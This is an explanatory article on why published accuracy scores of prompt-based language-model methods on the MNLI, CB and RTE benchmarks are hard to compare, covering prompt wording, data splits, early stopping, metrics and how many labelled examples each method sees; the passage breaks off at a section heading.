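# Why accuracy scores of prompt-based language-model methods are hard to compare across papers

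## How a prompt-based method produces an accuracy score

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next or, in some models, to every word that could fill a gap. Around 2020, researchers began to use this ability widely for classification. They reword a task as a text with something missing, let the model complete it, and translate the completion into an answer. Methods that work this way are called prompt-based, whether or not they also train the model further on examples.

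Researchers usually compare prompt-based methods by accuracy, the percentage of items in a benchmark (a public collection of items with known answers) that a system gets right. Most of the early papers used the same few benchmarks, but their scores often can't be ranked together. Two papers that share a benchmark can still differ in the items they score, the examples the model learns from, the wording of the prompt and the underlying model, and each of these can change the accuracy by several percentage points.

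### Three benchmarks

The MNLI, CB and RTE benchmarks appear often in this literature. All three test natural language inference, in which a system receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

MNLI is by far the largest, with about 433,000 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how it was built. Crowdworkers read a sentence, the premise, from one of ten kinds of English text, including travel guides, fiction and telephone conversations. They then wrote a new sentence, the hypothesis, for each of three classes: entailment (must be true given the premise), neutral (might be true) and contradiction (must be false). In one item the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain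 from dairy." The official label is neutral, though one of the four checkers whose labels appear in the paper chose entailment.

CB (CommitmentBank) has the same three classes and only a few hundred items. It belongs to SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SuperGLUE* after models had overtaken its predecessor, GLUE. Each CB premise contains a clause inside a larger sentence, and the hypothesis is that clause on its own. In a conversation about child care at work, for example, a speaker asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?" and the hypothesis is "they are setting a trend." Asking the question doesn't commit the speaker to the hypothesis being true or false, so the label is neutral. Because CB has relatively few neutral items, Wang and colleagues report both accuracy and F1, an average over the classes that falls when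 a system neglects the rare one. The two scores can differ widely, so a reader has to check which one a paper quotes.

RTE, which is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, merges data from four rounds of an older competition and has two classes, "entailment" and "not entailment". One item has the premise that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44, and the hypothesis "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The hypothesis is true, but it does not follow from the premise, so the correct answer is "not entailment".

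Each benchmark is divided into three parts, and this division is called a "split". The training set holds examples to learn from, the development set is for choosing settings, and the test set is for the final score. The organisers of MNLI and SuperGLUE keep the test labels private, and many published scores, including all those in the table further down, come from development sets instead.

### What the old benchmarks still do

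These tasks no longer separate strong models well. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, given an instruction and no examples, scored 88.9% on MNLI and 91.3% on RTE. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 87.8% and 70.8% after training on each task's full training set. Many benchmarks have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores no longer differ reliably. Older benchmarks were more often saturated.

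MNLI, RTE and CB are now useful only as test beds. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used MNLI and RTE to study what produces a high score. When they deleted every noun from the items, Qwen3.8-27B kept 63% of its above-chance performance on MNLI. They then wrote new items that no model could have seen, and the pattern persisted on those that imitated MNLI's style. They conclude that models exploit stylistic cues in the hypotheses and that memorization of the benchmark is not the main explanation.

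Other researchers use the tasks to compare training techniques on small models. *Stabilizing the Dynamic Low-Rank Training* (2026) compares efficient ways of adapting a model on six SuperGLUE tasks, including CB and RTE. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) includes RTE in its experiments, with ten random seeds per method. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) compares pre-training methods on SuperGLUE using models of 500 million and one billion parameters, several of which score around 50% on RTE, about what guessing would give.

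Scores from newer models are still hard to compare. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used one prompt wording per task and warn that other wordings, or letting the models answer freely, could change the absolute scores.

### One item, from text to percentage

The Reeve item shows how a label comes out of a text predictor. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, used a very short template for RTE, the template being the fixed wording into which a task input goes. They wrote the premise, a question mark, a gap, a comma and then the hypothesis. With the premise shortened, the item becomes:

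> Dana Reeve … has died of lung cancer at age 44 …? (gap), Christopher Reeve had an accident.

Next comes the verbalizer, the mapping from each class to a word that stands for it. Here entailment becomes "Yes" and not entailment becomes "No". The language model then computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary as a filler for the gap, and the method looks only at the scores of the two verbalizer words. If *a* is the score of "Yes" and *b* the score of "No", the probability of entailment is

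p(entailment) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a score of 2.1 and "No" a score of 3.0. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71. The method predicts not entailment, which is correct. The prediction would be the same even if the model had given a third word, such as "Sadly", a higher score than both.

The method repeats these steps for every other item. RTE's development set has 277 items, so 200 correct predictions give an accuracy of 72.2%, and each correct prediction adds 0.36 points. Because 131 of the items are entailments, a program that always answered "not entailment" would score 52.7%, which makes the baseline slightly higher than 50%.

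Other researchers worded the prompt for the same item differently. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote the premise, then "question:" and the hypothesis, then "True or False? answer:". GPT-3 predicts what comes next and cannot fill gaps, so the answer has to come at the end, and the verbalizer words are "True" and "False". In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) again used a gap and the words "yes" and "no", but they put the hypothesis before the premise and combined several templates. The terminology varies too. Schick and Schütze call a template a "pattern", and Gao and colleagues call the verbalizer's words "label words".

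### Three families of method

Prompt-based methods differ most in what they do with labelled examples. Researchers call these examples shots and write their number as *K*. Some count *K* per class, and others count it in total.

In **in-context learning**, the prompt contains a series of solved items, each in the template with its answer filled in, followed by the item to solve. The model picks up the pattern from the solved items without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). Brown and colleagues made the approach famous with GPT-3. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens, or word pieces, that the model could take in at once.

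**Prompt-based fine-tuning** changes the model's weights. It turns the labelled examples into completed prompts and adjusts the model so that the right verbalizer word becomes more probable in each. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new output layer and trains it from scratch. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, that means 2,048 new parameters, as Gao and colleagues point out, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no parameters because it reuses the model's existing word predictor.

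**Prompt tuning** lies between the two. It keeps the model frozen and trains only a short sequence of vectors added in front of the input. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes these "soft tokens" as vectors of the same size as the model's internal representation of a word. They need not correspond to any real word. Prefix tuning is similar but adds such vectors at every layer.

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, noted that researchers were using "prompt tuning" for any of the three families or a mixture of them. They use the term themselves for training a whole model on prompts. Two "prompt tuning" accuracies on RTE may therefore come from training the whole model in one paper and almost none of it in another.

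### A score has seven inputs

The pipeline has more moving parts than the method's name suggests. One way to keep track of them is to write the score as a function:

accuracy = f(*T*, *L*, *S*, *P*, *B*, *D*, *r*)

*T* is the set of items scored, and *L* is the set of labelled examples the method may use. *S* is the selection procedure, which is how the researchers chose the prompt, the training settings and when to stop training. *P* is the prompt, meaning the template and verbalizer together. *B* is the backbone, the pre-trained model the method builds on. *D* is the decoding, the way the model's output becomes an answer. The Reeve example used label scoring, which compares only the verbalizer words, but a researcher can also let the model write freely and search its text for an answer.

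The last input, *r*, is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The same seed reproduces the same "random" choices, such as which training examples a method receives and in what order. In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, every model run with seed 1 and a budget of four examples received training examples 550 to 553, and each other seed started at a different place in the list.

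The method named in a paper's title, such as in-context learning or prompt-based fine-tuning, fixes the general form of *f* but leaves most of its inputs open. Authors tend to put the method's name in the abstract and main table, and much of the rest in appendices. Brown and colleagues printed their exact task wordings in Appendix G. Gao and colleagues used appendices for the details of their hyperparameter search and for the experiment showing that a larger development set confers a significant advantage. Anyone who copies a number from a main table into a new comparison can easily omit those details.

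### Four scores on RTE

The table lists four RTE development-set accuracies from three papers. All the methods had 32 training examples. Schick and Schütze's pattern-exploiting training (PET) and Gao and colleagues' LM-BFF are both forms of prompt-based fine-tuning. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over five random draws of the data.

| Method | Source | Accuracy on RTE (%) | Backbone | Use of the 32 examples | Template |
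|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Brown and colleagues | 72.9 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | in the prompt | one, hand-written |
| PET | Schick and Schütze | 69.8 | ALBERT-xxlarge, 223 million | fine-tuning | several, hand-written |
| LM-BFF, manual | Gao and colleagues | 69.1 (3.6) | RoBERTa-large, 355 million | fine-tuning | one, hand-written |
| LM-BFF, searched | Gao and colleagues | 73.9 (2.2) | RoBERTa-large, 355 million | fine-tuning | one, found by search |

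LM-BFF with a searched template has the highest score in the accuracy column, one point above GPT-3. That is a difference of about three of the 277 items.

Only the two LM-BFF rows come close to a controlled comparison. They share a backbone, a number of examples and a training procedure, but use different templates. Their scores differ by 4.8 points, more than the 3.1 points between GPT-3 and PET, and LM-BFF ranks last in the table with the manual template and first with the searched one. The wording is not quite the only difference, because the search also used a second language model, T5, to generate templates and 32 further labelled examples, Gao and colleagues' development set, to choose among them.

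PET's score in the table could just as easily have been different. Schick and Schütze also ran PET with the template that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3, which raised RTE accuracy from 69.8% to 71.8%. Using both sets of templates together raised it to 74.7%. If they had made that version their main result, PET would rank first in the table, with the same backbone and the same 32 examples.

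GPT-3 is 785 times larger than the model used with PET. It was given a new draw of 32 examples for each item it answered, while PET was trained on one fixed set. PET also used unlabelled examples, which its ensemble of fine-tuned models labelled to train a final classifier; GPT-3 used none. Schick and Schütze took their settings from their earlier work without tuning them on development data, whereas Gao and colleagues tried several settings for each draw of the data and kept the best. A gap of 3.1 points could come from any of these differences, or from several that partly cancel out.

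The table also doesn't show how much PET's score might vary on another run. Webson and Pavlick rebuilt the core of the method on ALBERT, without the ensemble of templates or the unlabelled data, and tested it on RTE with 32 examples. Their median accuracy was 70.2%, close to the published 69.8%. The standard deviation across templates and seeds was 6.3 points, more than the gap between the top and bottom scores in the table.

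## Which examples are scored: development sets, test sets and custom splits

The RTE scores of GPT-3, PET and the two versions of LM-BFF all come from the same 277 development examples, but in many published comparisons the systems are not scored on the same examples. "Accuracy on RTE" can mean accuracy on the official test set, the whole development set or half of it, and the same model's score can differ by several points between them.

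### The official sizes

The sizes below are for the files that researchers download from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. Its version of SuperGLUE contains CB and RTE, and its version of GLUE contains MNLI and the same RTE data.

| Benchmark | Training | Development | Test (labels hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 392,702 | 9,815 | 9,796 |
| MNLI, mismatched | same training set | 9,832 | 9,847 |
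| RTE | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 |
| CB | 250 | 56 | 250 |

Some papers give sizes that differ from those in the table. Wang and colleagues, who introduced SuperGLUE, reported 57 development items for CB, and 2,500 training, 278 development and 300 test items for RTE. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) repeats the 57 and the 278, while *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) gives the same sizes as the table. GPT-3's scores confirm the table's development-set sizes for CB and RTE. Its 82.1% on CB is 46 correct answers out of 56, and no number of correct answers out of 57 rounds to 82.1%. Its 72.9% on RTE is 202 out of 277 and can't come from 278 items.

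MNLI's development set is slightly smaller than the one its creators collected. Williams and colleagues gathered 20,000 development pairs, 2,000 from each of ten kinds of text, and each pair received labels from five people. If no three of them agreed, the pair got a dash instead of an official label, and Williams and colleagues asked researchers to leave it out of evaluations. The two development sections in the table add up to 19,647 pairs, so 353, or 1.8%, are missing. A script that kept the unlabelled pairs from the original files would count each of them as an error, which would lower a model's score on the matched section from 90% to 88.3%.

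### Why papers report development scores

Benchmark organisers hide test labels so that nobody can tune a system to them. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) scores systems through a website. Researchers run their system on the unlabelled test items and upload the predictions, and the site returns a score for each task. SuperGLUE works the same way and limits each user to two submissions a day and six a month.

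That allowance is enough for a team submitting one finished system, but few-shot research needs many runs. In *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared five ways of training a model and ran each 20 times on the smaller tasks. At six submissions a month, those 100 runs would have taken nearly 17 months to submit. Chen and colleagues say the submission limits are why so many researchers use the development set as a test set, and they also avoided the test servers.

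Brown and colleagues often could not run GPT-3 on a test server because it was too large. They submitted the largest model's few-shot answers for SuperGLUE and two other benchmarks, and reported development-set results wherever else the test labels were private.

The way GLUE is distributed also encourages scoring on development sets. In Hugging Face's copy, MNLI test items have −1 in place of a label, so computing accuracy on the test file gives 0%. The copy's settings for automatic evaluation point to the development set. *EmbBERT* (2025), on a language model that fits in two megabytes of memory, follows earlier work in using GLUE's development sets as test sets throughout.

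Public development labels create a risk that the examples appear in a model's pre-training data, and a risk that researchers choose their settings on the same examples they use to report scores.

### The same systems on both sets

Schick and Schütze report scores on both the development and test sets for GPT-3, PET and iPET, with each method using 32 labelled examples. iPET is a variant of PET that trains several generations of models, each on a larger set of examples labelled by earlier generations.

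| Method | CB accuracy, development | CB accuracy, test | CB F1, development | CB F1, test | RTE accuracy, development | RTE accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| PET | 85.1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 |
| iPET | 92.9 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 70.8 |

The gap between development and test accuracy varies by method and task, so a reader cannot convert one score to the other by subtracting a fixed amount. On RTE the drops are similar, at 3.9, 2.6 and 3.2 points. On CB, GPT-3 scores 6.5 points lower on the test set than on the development set while PET scores 2.1 points higher, so PET's lead over GPT-3 grows from 3.0 points to 11.6. Part of this change is due to chance, since one item is worth 1.8 points on a set of 56.

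Tuning on the development set can't explain PET's drop on the RTE test set, because Schick and Schütze took PET's settings from earlier work. The RTE test items are probably a little harder than the development items, which would also explain some of GPT-3's drop.

iPET beats GPT-3 on RTE on both sets. But a reader who finds GPT-3's development score in one paper (72.9%) and iPET's test score in another (70.8%) will conclude the opposite.

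Averages over the whole suite hide most of these changes. PET's mean across SuperGLUE's eight tasks changes only from 74.1 to 74.0 between the two sets, but its accuracy on WSC, a task about what a pronoun refers to, rises by 8.3 points.

### Stopping training on the items that give the score

Most of the systems in the previous table make little use of the development set. Other papers use it both to choose a version of the model and to report its accuracy. Researchers often use early stopping, where they test the model after each epoch (each pass through the training data), stop when it no longer improves, and keep the best version. If they test on the development set and then report accuracy on that set, they have chosen the version that happens to do best on those examples.

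Chen and colleagues measured how using the scored items to decide when to stop training affects accuracy on RTE. They split the 277 development items in half and always reported accuracy on the second half. In one condition they also used the second half to decide when to stop, and in the other they used the first half. They trained RoBERTa-base for up to 50 epochs, stopping after ten epochs without improvement.

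Chen and colleagues did this with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and with four methods that leave most or all of the original weights unchanged: prefix tuning, adapters, LoRA and BitFit. Adapters are small extra layers, LoRA learns a compact correction to the weight matrices, and BitFit updates only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each step. The researchers ran each combination 20 times with different seeds. To decide when to stop training, they tried both accuracy and loss, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answers.

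| Method | Stop by loss, other half | Stop by loss, scored half | Stop by accuracy, other half | Stop by accuracy, scored half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Adapters | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.6 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 67.2 |
| LoRA | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| BitFit | 70.8 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Prefix tuning scores about nine points higher when the same half of the development set is used for both early stopping and scoring, while full fine-tuning scores at most 0.3 points higher. This narrows the gap between the two methods from about 21 points to between 12 and 13. With separate halves, prefix tuning is only about five points better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 52.7% on the full development set. When one half is used for both, prefix tuning still looks weak, but it appears to have learned the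 task.

After each training epoch, a model's accuracy on about 138 items depends partly on how good the model is and partly on chance. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on the scored half therefore also selects for luck on those items, which inflates the score. When the epoch is chosen on the other half, luck there has little to do with luck on the scored half, so the inflation disappears on average.

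The advantage grows with how much accuracy varies between epochs. If the accuracies of ten epochs were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best would lie about 1.5σ above their average. A method with a standard deviation of half a point would gain about 0.8 points, and one with a standard deviation of five points would gain nearly eight. Real gains are smaller because neighbouring epochs tend to have similar accuracies, but a method whose accuracy varies more still gains more.

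Chen and colleagues suggest the same reason for prefix tuning's large gain, since it is highly unstable to train. Their BitFit results complicate this explanation. With separate halves, BitFit's accuracy varied more from run to run than any other method's, with a standard deviation above ten points, yet it gained only 0.5 or 1.4 points. A run that starts badly and stays bad probably has no lucky epoch to pick, so the gain depends on instability within a run. Differences between runs inflate a score when researchers report only their best run.

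LoRA also gained more when training was stopped based on accuracy (2.6 points) than when it was stopped based on loss (0.7 points). That makes sense, because stopping by accuracy selects directly for the reported score.

Chen and colleagues report that the papers introducing prompt tuning and P-tuning v2 (a form of prefix tuning), along with some work on adapters, used the same examples to choose a model and to report its score. The original LoRA and BitFit papers used separate sets. A table that copies published scores for prompt tuning and LoRA therefore gives prompt tuning an advantage unrelated to the method itself.

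The experiment covers only one task and one small model, and its halves contain very few examples. With MNLI's 9,815 matched items, the chance variation in scores from the choice of items would be about eight times smaller.

### Splits that researchers make themselves

One remedy is to set aside some training items for deciding when to stop training. For their main comparison of 12 datasets, Chen and colleagues trained on 90% of each training set, used the other 10% to decide when to stop, and treated the official development set as the test set. The scored items then don't affect training or when it stops, but the method has a tenth less training data. On CB, this leaves 225 items for training and 25 for deciding when to stop, so each of those 25 changes the accuracy on the held-out items by four points.

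Some scores also changed with the new split. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on RTE reached 78.9% in the experiment with halves and 73.8% under the 90/10 split. Chen and colleagues used loss as the stopping signal for both figures, but they changed the examples used for scoring, the examples used to decide when to stop training, and the amount of training data. Prefix tuning scored about 57% both times.

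*IAPT* (2024), which proposes a new form of prompt tuning, instead splits the official development set in half for tasks with fewer than 10,000 samples, including RTE. It uses one half to choose settings and the other for testing. This keeps the training set whole but leaves about 139 test items for RTE and 50 for the reasoning task COPA, so a single answer changes accuracy by 0.7 points on RTE and two points on COPA.

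Papers that all claim to test on RTE's development set can use different splits. One trains on 2,490 examples and scores all 277 development items, another trains on 2,241 and scores all 277, and a third scores only about 139. A reader can't convert a score on half the items into a score on all of them without the individual predictions.

Scores are also hard to compare when papers use different versions of a dataset. Wang and colleagues built CB from the larger CommitmentBank by keeping only items with more than 80% annotator agreement, and they drew a new split. A score on the original CommitmentBank therefore covers a different set of items, which are probably less clear-cut. SuperGLUE's rules require systems on the leaderboard to use its own files because some other public versions divide the data differently.

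### Matched and mismatched MNLI

MNLI has two official development sets and two official test sets, with one matched and one mismatched set in each pair. The training data covers five kinds of text: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. The matched sets contain new items of the same five kinds. The mismatched sets contain five other kinds: letters, face-to-face conversations, the report on the September 11 attacks, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press and short articles on linguistics. Williams and colleagues included them to test how well a system handles kinds of text that were not in its training data.

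GLUE's organisers score both sections. Many papers give only one, usually labelled "MNLI", and Chen and colleagues, for example, report matched accuracy.

The mismatched section is easier for models with few examples, although its name suggests that it is harder. Gao and colleagues tested seven setups on RoBERTa-large without the full training set, ranging from no examples to fine-tuning on 16 per class, and each scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on the mismatched section. Fine-tuning with their hand-written template reached 68.3% on matched items and 70.5% on mismatched ones. With the full training set, accuracy was slightly higher on matched items (89.8%) than on mismatched ones (89.5%).

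A model trained on 48 examples has had little exposure to any kind of text in that training, so the matched items give it no real advantage. Before this training, the model already scored 0.9 points higher on the mismatched section, which suggests that those items are slightly easier for RoBERTa. The hand-written template's two scores differ by 2.2 points, about as much as many of the improvements that few-shot papers report.

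The kind of text matters more within a section. ESIM, a neural network that Williams and colleagues trained in 2017, scored 74.8% on government documents and 67.9% on Slate articles. Both belong to the matched section, so anyone who scores a small sample of it should check that the sample has the same mix of texts as the whole section.

### Accuracy or F1 on CB

CB's F1, the average over its three classes, can differ widely from its accuracy even when the predictions are the same. For a single class,

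F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of items that the system correctly assigned to the class, FP the number that it wrongly assigned to it, and FN the number of items in the class that it missed.

A system that always predicts the most common class gets 121 of the 250 items in CB's test set right, an accuracy of 48.4%. Its F1 is 2 × 121 / (2 × 121 + 129), or 65.2%, for that class and zero for each of the other two. The average F1 is 21.7%, less than half the accuracy. Wang and colleagues report the same average for this baseline.

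The same arithmetic helps interpret the scores of few-shot methods. A system that gets no neutral item right can't have an F1 above 66.7%. GPT-3 and PET both score below that on the development and test sets, even though their accuracies are between 75% and 88%. They probably missed nearly all the neutral items, while iPET must have got some of them right.

F1 is also less steady than accuracy, because it depends heavily on a few items. If five of the 56 development items were neutral, a system that went from getting every item right to missing two of the neutral ones would lose 3.6 points of accuracy but nearly ten points of F1. Similarly, iPET's F1 fell more than its accuracy from the development set to the test set, by 12.5 points compared with 4.1.

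Which system scores higher can depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, an older model, on all 250 of CB's training examples, and it reached an accuracy of 83.6% and an F1 of 75.7% on the test set. PET, with 32 examples, had a higher accuracy, 87.2%, but a lower F1, 60.2%. SuperGLUE's leaderboard averages the two metrics, which gives BERT about 80 and PET about 74.

Copying these scores takes some care because Wang and colleagues print CB's F1 before its accuracy, Schick and Schütze print accuracy first, and Chen and colleagues report only F1.

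### Subsets in current benchmarks

Newer benchmarks are larger and cost more to run, which gives researchers another reason to score only part of them. SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, has 2,294 tasks, and running them all can cost thousands of dollars per model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines how evaluations are reported for agents, systems in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "silent subsetting" for scoring part of a benchmark without saying so or without explaining how that part was chosen. They consider it reasonable to use a subset as long as this is disclosed.

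Under their scoring rules, a paper that reports testing on "500 problems from SWE-bench Verified" gets full credit for naming its subset. A paper that reports using the test set without giving its size gets only partial credit.

Even the number of questions in a benchmark can be uncertain. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compares the number of questions given in each benchmark's documentation with the number in the released files. The two agree for only three benchmarks. CyberMetric's documentation gives 10,000 questions, but its files contain 10,180. For another task, CTI-ATE, the published figure of 397 is the number of attack techniques, and there are 60 questions. The audit covers three of the six tasks in the SECURE benchmark and states which three.

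These differences enter other papers when authors copy scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports, and in eight they reran the competing models under a single setup.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic warning for such cases. It flags a model's scores on a benchmark if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range (five points for accuracy), either between setups or between the parties that report them. GPT-3's two CB accuracies, 6.5 points apart, would trigger the warning. Its two RTE scores, 3.9 points apart, would not, although mixing them up is enough to put GPT-3 ahead of iPET.

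## How many labelled examples a method sees, and which ones

Two papers can score the same RTE items but give their methods very different amounts of labelled data. Both may call their setup "few-shot", although the term doesn't specify a number of examples. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (Samuel, 2024) repeats GPT-3's evaluation with DeBERTa, a gap-filling model, and uses "few-shot" for anything from 4 to 64 examples, depending on the task.

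### Per class or in total

Gao and colleagues, like some others, count *K* per class, and they use 16. That comes to 32 examples on RTE, 48 on MNLI and 96 on TREC, a question-sorting task with six classes. A method trained on 32 examples in total therefore gets as much data as theirs on RTE, but a third less on MNLI.

Some papers count examples per class for some tasks and in total for others. In *CROSSFIT*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) built 160 small tasks from public datasets, with 16 examples per class for classification and 32 in total for tasks such as question answering.

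Setting the number of examples per class also fixes the class proportions. Schick and Schütze instead shuffled each training set and took the first 32 examples, which left the proportions to chance. This matters on CB, where neutral items are rare. If one item in 16 were neutral, a random set of 32 would contain two on average, and about one set in eight would contain none.

What counts as one example can vary. In MultiRC, a SuperGLUE reading task, each question has several candidate answers, and the system must judge each one. Schick and Schütze followed GPT-3's setup and took 32 questions, which gave them more than 32 training examples.

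### Five budgets

Protocols from 2020 and 2021 differ in how many labelled examples they use. GPT-3 received 32 solved examples in its prompt. Schick and Schütze published the 32 training examples they used for each SuperGLUE task under the name FewGLUE. Gao and colleagues' LM-BFF uses 16 training examples per class, plus a development set of the same size for choosing settings.

*FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) allows 64 labels per task and splits them at random, several times, into 32 for training and 32 for development. *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides training sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples in total and no development set. It includes MNLI but not RTE or CB.

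| Protocol | How it counts | Examples per prompt or training run on RTE | Development labels | Labels behind the RTE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | in total | 32, new for each question | none | about 2,420 |
| FewGLUE | in total | 32, always the same | none | 32 |
| LM-BFF | per class | 32, in five random draws | 32 per draw | 64 per draw, up to 320 in all |
| FewNLU | in total | 32, in four random divisions | 32 per division | 64 |
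| CLUES | in total | RTE not included | none | none (10, 20 or 30 per draw on MNLI) |

The first four protocols all give the method 32 RTE examples at a time, but the number of labels used to produce the score ranges from 32 to about 2,420. Papers don't always make clear which number they report. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of several benchmarks lists 32 shots for FewGLUE and 64 for FewNLU, although a model trains on 32 examples in both.

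### New examples for every question

The GPT-3 evaluation used a new draw of 32 training examples for every RTE or CB question. For the 277 questions in RTE's development set, that makes 8,864 examples drawn, with repeats, from a pool of 2,490. If the draws were independent, about 97% of the pool, or 2,420 labelled examples, appeared in at least one prompt. CB has far fewer training examples, so practically all of them would have appeared.

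Each answer still depends on only 32 labels, but redrawing the examples for every question averages out the effect of drawing a good or bad set. Suppose that half of all possible sets of 32 bring a model to 80% accuracy and the other half bring it to 60%. A researcher who uses one set throughout will report either 80% or 60%, while one who redraws for every question will report about 70% nearly every time. That is a good estimate of the method's average accuracy, but no one who has only 32 labelled examples would get that result.

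GPT-3's developers drew a new random set of examples for each question on most SuperGLUE tasks. For MultiRC and WSC, they used one random set for every question, so those two scores depend more on which examples were drawn.

Drawing new examples for each question takes little compute when the examples only go into a prompt, but a method that fine-tunes would have to train a new model each time. One PET training run took Schick and Schütze about 45 minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, 277 runs would take almost nine days, and PET trains three models for each of its templates.

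Gao and colleagues average in a more limited way. One version of their method, LM-BFF, fine-tunes the model and also puts solved examples in front of each test item. It samples these several times from the 32 training examples and combines the predictions. This reduces the effect of which examples are shown with each item, but not the effect of which 32 were chosen for training.

### Data that the budget leaves out

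The number of shots counts only labelled examples of the task itself. PET also trains its final classifier on up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task. RTE and CB have too few training examples for this, so Schick and Schütze added random MNLI examples to bring each set to 20,000. About 88% of the RTE set and nearly 99% of the CB set came from MNLI.

They also tested PET without the final classifier, which is trained on unlabelled data, and used the fine-tuned models directly. RTE accuracy fell from 69.8% to 66.4%, which would have widened GPT-3's lead from 3.1 points to 6.5. On CB, accuracy fell by 1.2 points but F1 rose from 59.4% to 76.2%. Over CB, RTE and MultiRC together, PET did slightly better without the unlabelled data, so its overall standing does not depend on that data. Zheng and colleagues, who re-ran several methods of this kind, found that unlabelled data generally added one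 or two points on average.

A method can also use extra labels through a helper model. To find solved examples that resemble a test item, Gao and colleagues used SBERT, a sentence-comparison model trained on labelled data from MNLI and from SNLI, a similar benchmark. Their MNLI score with solved examples in the prompt therefore depends partly on labels outside the budget of 48. They acknowledge this and also tried a plain RoBERTa encoder. Accuracy on SNLI was nearly the same (79.5% against 79.7%), so the extra labels probably gave little advantage there.

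Ye and colleagues deliberately leave many more labels out of *K*, because they study whether training on some tasks helps a model learn others. In one experiment, a model was first trained on 57 classification tasks and then learned eight inference tasks from a few examples each. On average, it scored 17% higher in relative terms than a model without the earlier training. Under Ye and colleagues' sampling rules, the 57 tasks contain more than 3,600 labelled examples, none of which count towards *K* for the inference tasks.

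### How much the draw matters

Schick and Schütze measured how the choice of 32 labelled examples affects PET by running it on FewGLUE and on two other random draws. They left out the unlabelled data so that only the labelled examples changed.

| Training set | CB accuracy | CB F1 | RTE accuracy | Average with MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewGLUE | 83.9 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Second draw | 82.1 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 63.2 |
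| Third draw | 87.5 | 84.0 | 61.4 | 67.6 |

On RTE, FewGLUE gave the highest accuracy of the three draws by five points, or 14 of the 277 questions. On CB, accuracy varied by 5.4 points across the draws, but F1 varied by almost 27. The second draw's F1 is below 66.7%, the highest score possible for a system that misses every neutral item. That set may have contained very few neutral examples, though Schick and Schütze don't report the class counts. GPT-3's average on the same three tasks is 65.4, so PET scores higher with two of the draws and lower with the other.

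How much accuracy varies with the examples drawn also depends on the method. Gao and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on five draws, each with its own training and development set. On MNLI, the standard deviation was 6.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 2.3 for prompt-based fine-tuning with a manual template, and 0.7 for in-context learning. On RTE, the figures were 3.9, 3.6 and 1.4.

This fits an explanation from Schick and Schütze. GPT-3's developers had told them that the exact choice of examples had little effect on the model's scores. Schick and Schütze suspect this is because in-context learning gains less from examples than training does.

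When a method uses a small fixed set of examples, its accuracy may depend on which examples are chosen. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested the largest GPT-3 model with five random sets of examples, using each set for every question. With four examples, the model's accuracy averaged 58.7% on RTE, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points across sets, and 45.2% on CB, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. With eight examples, the standard deviations were 5.8 and 11.3 points.

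### One public set or several draws

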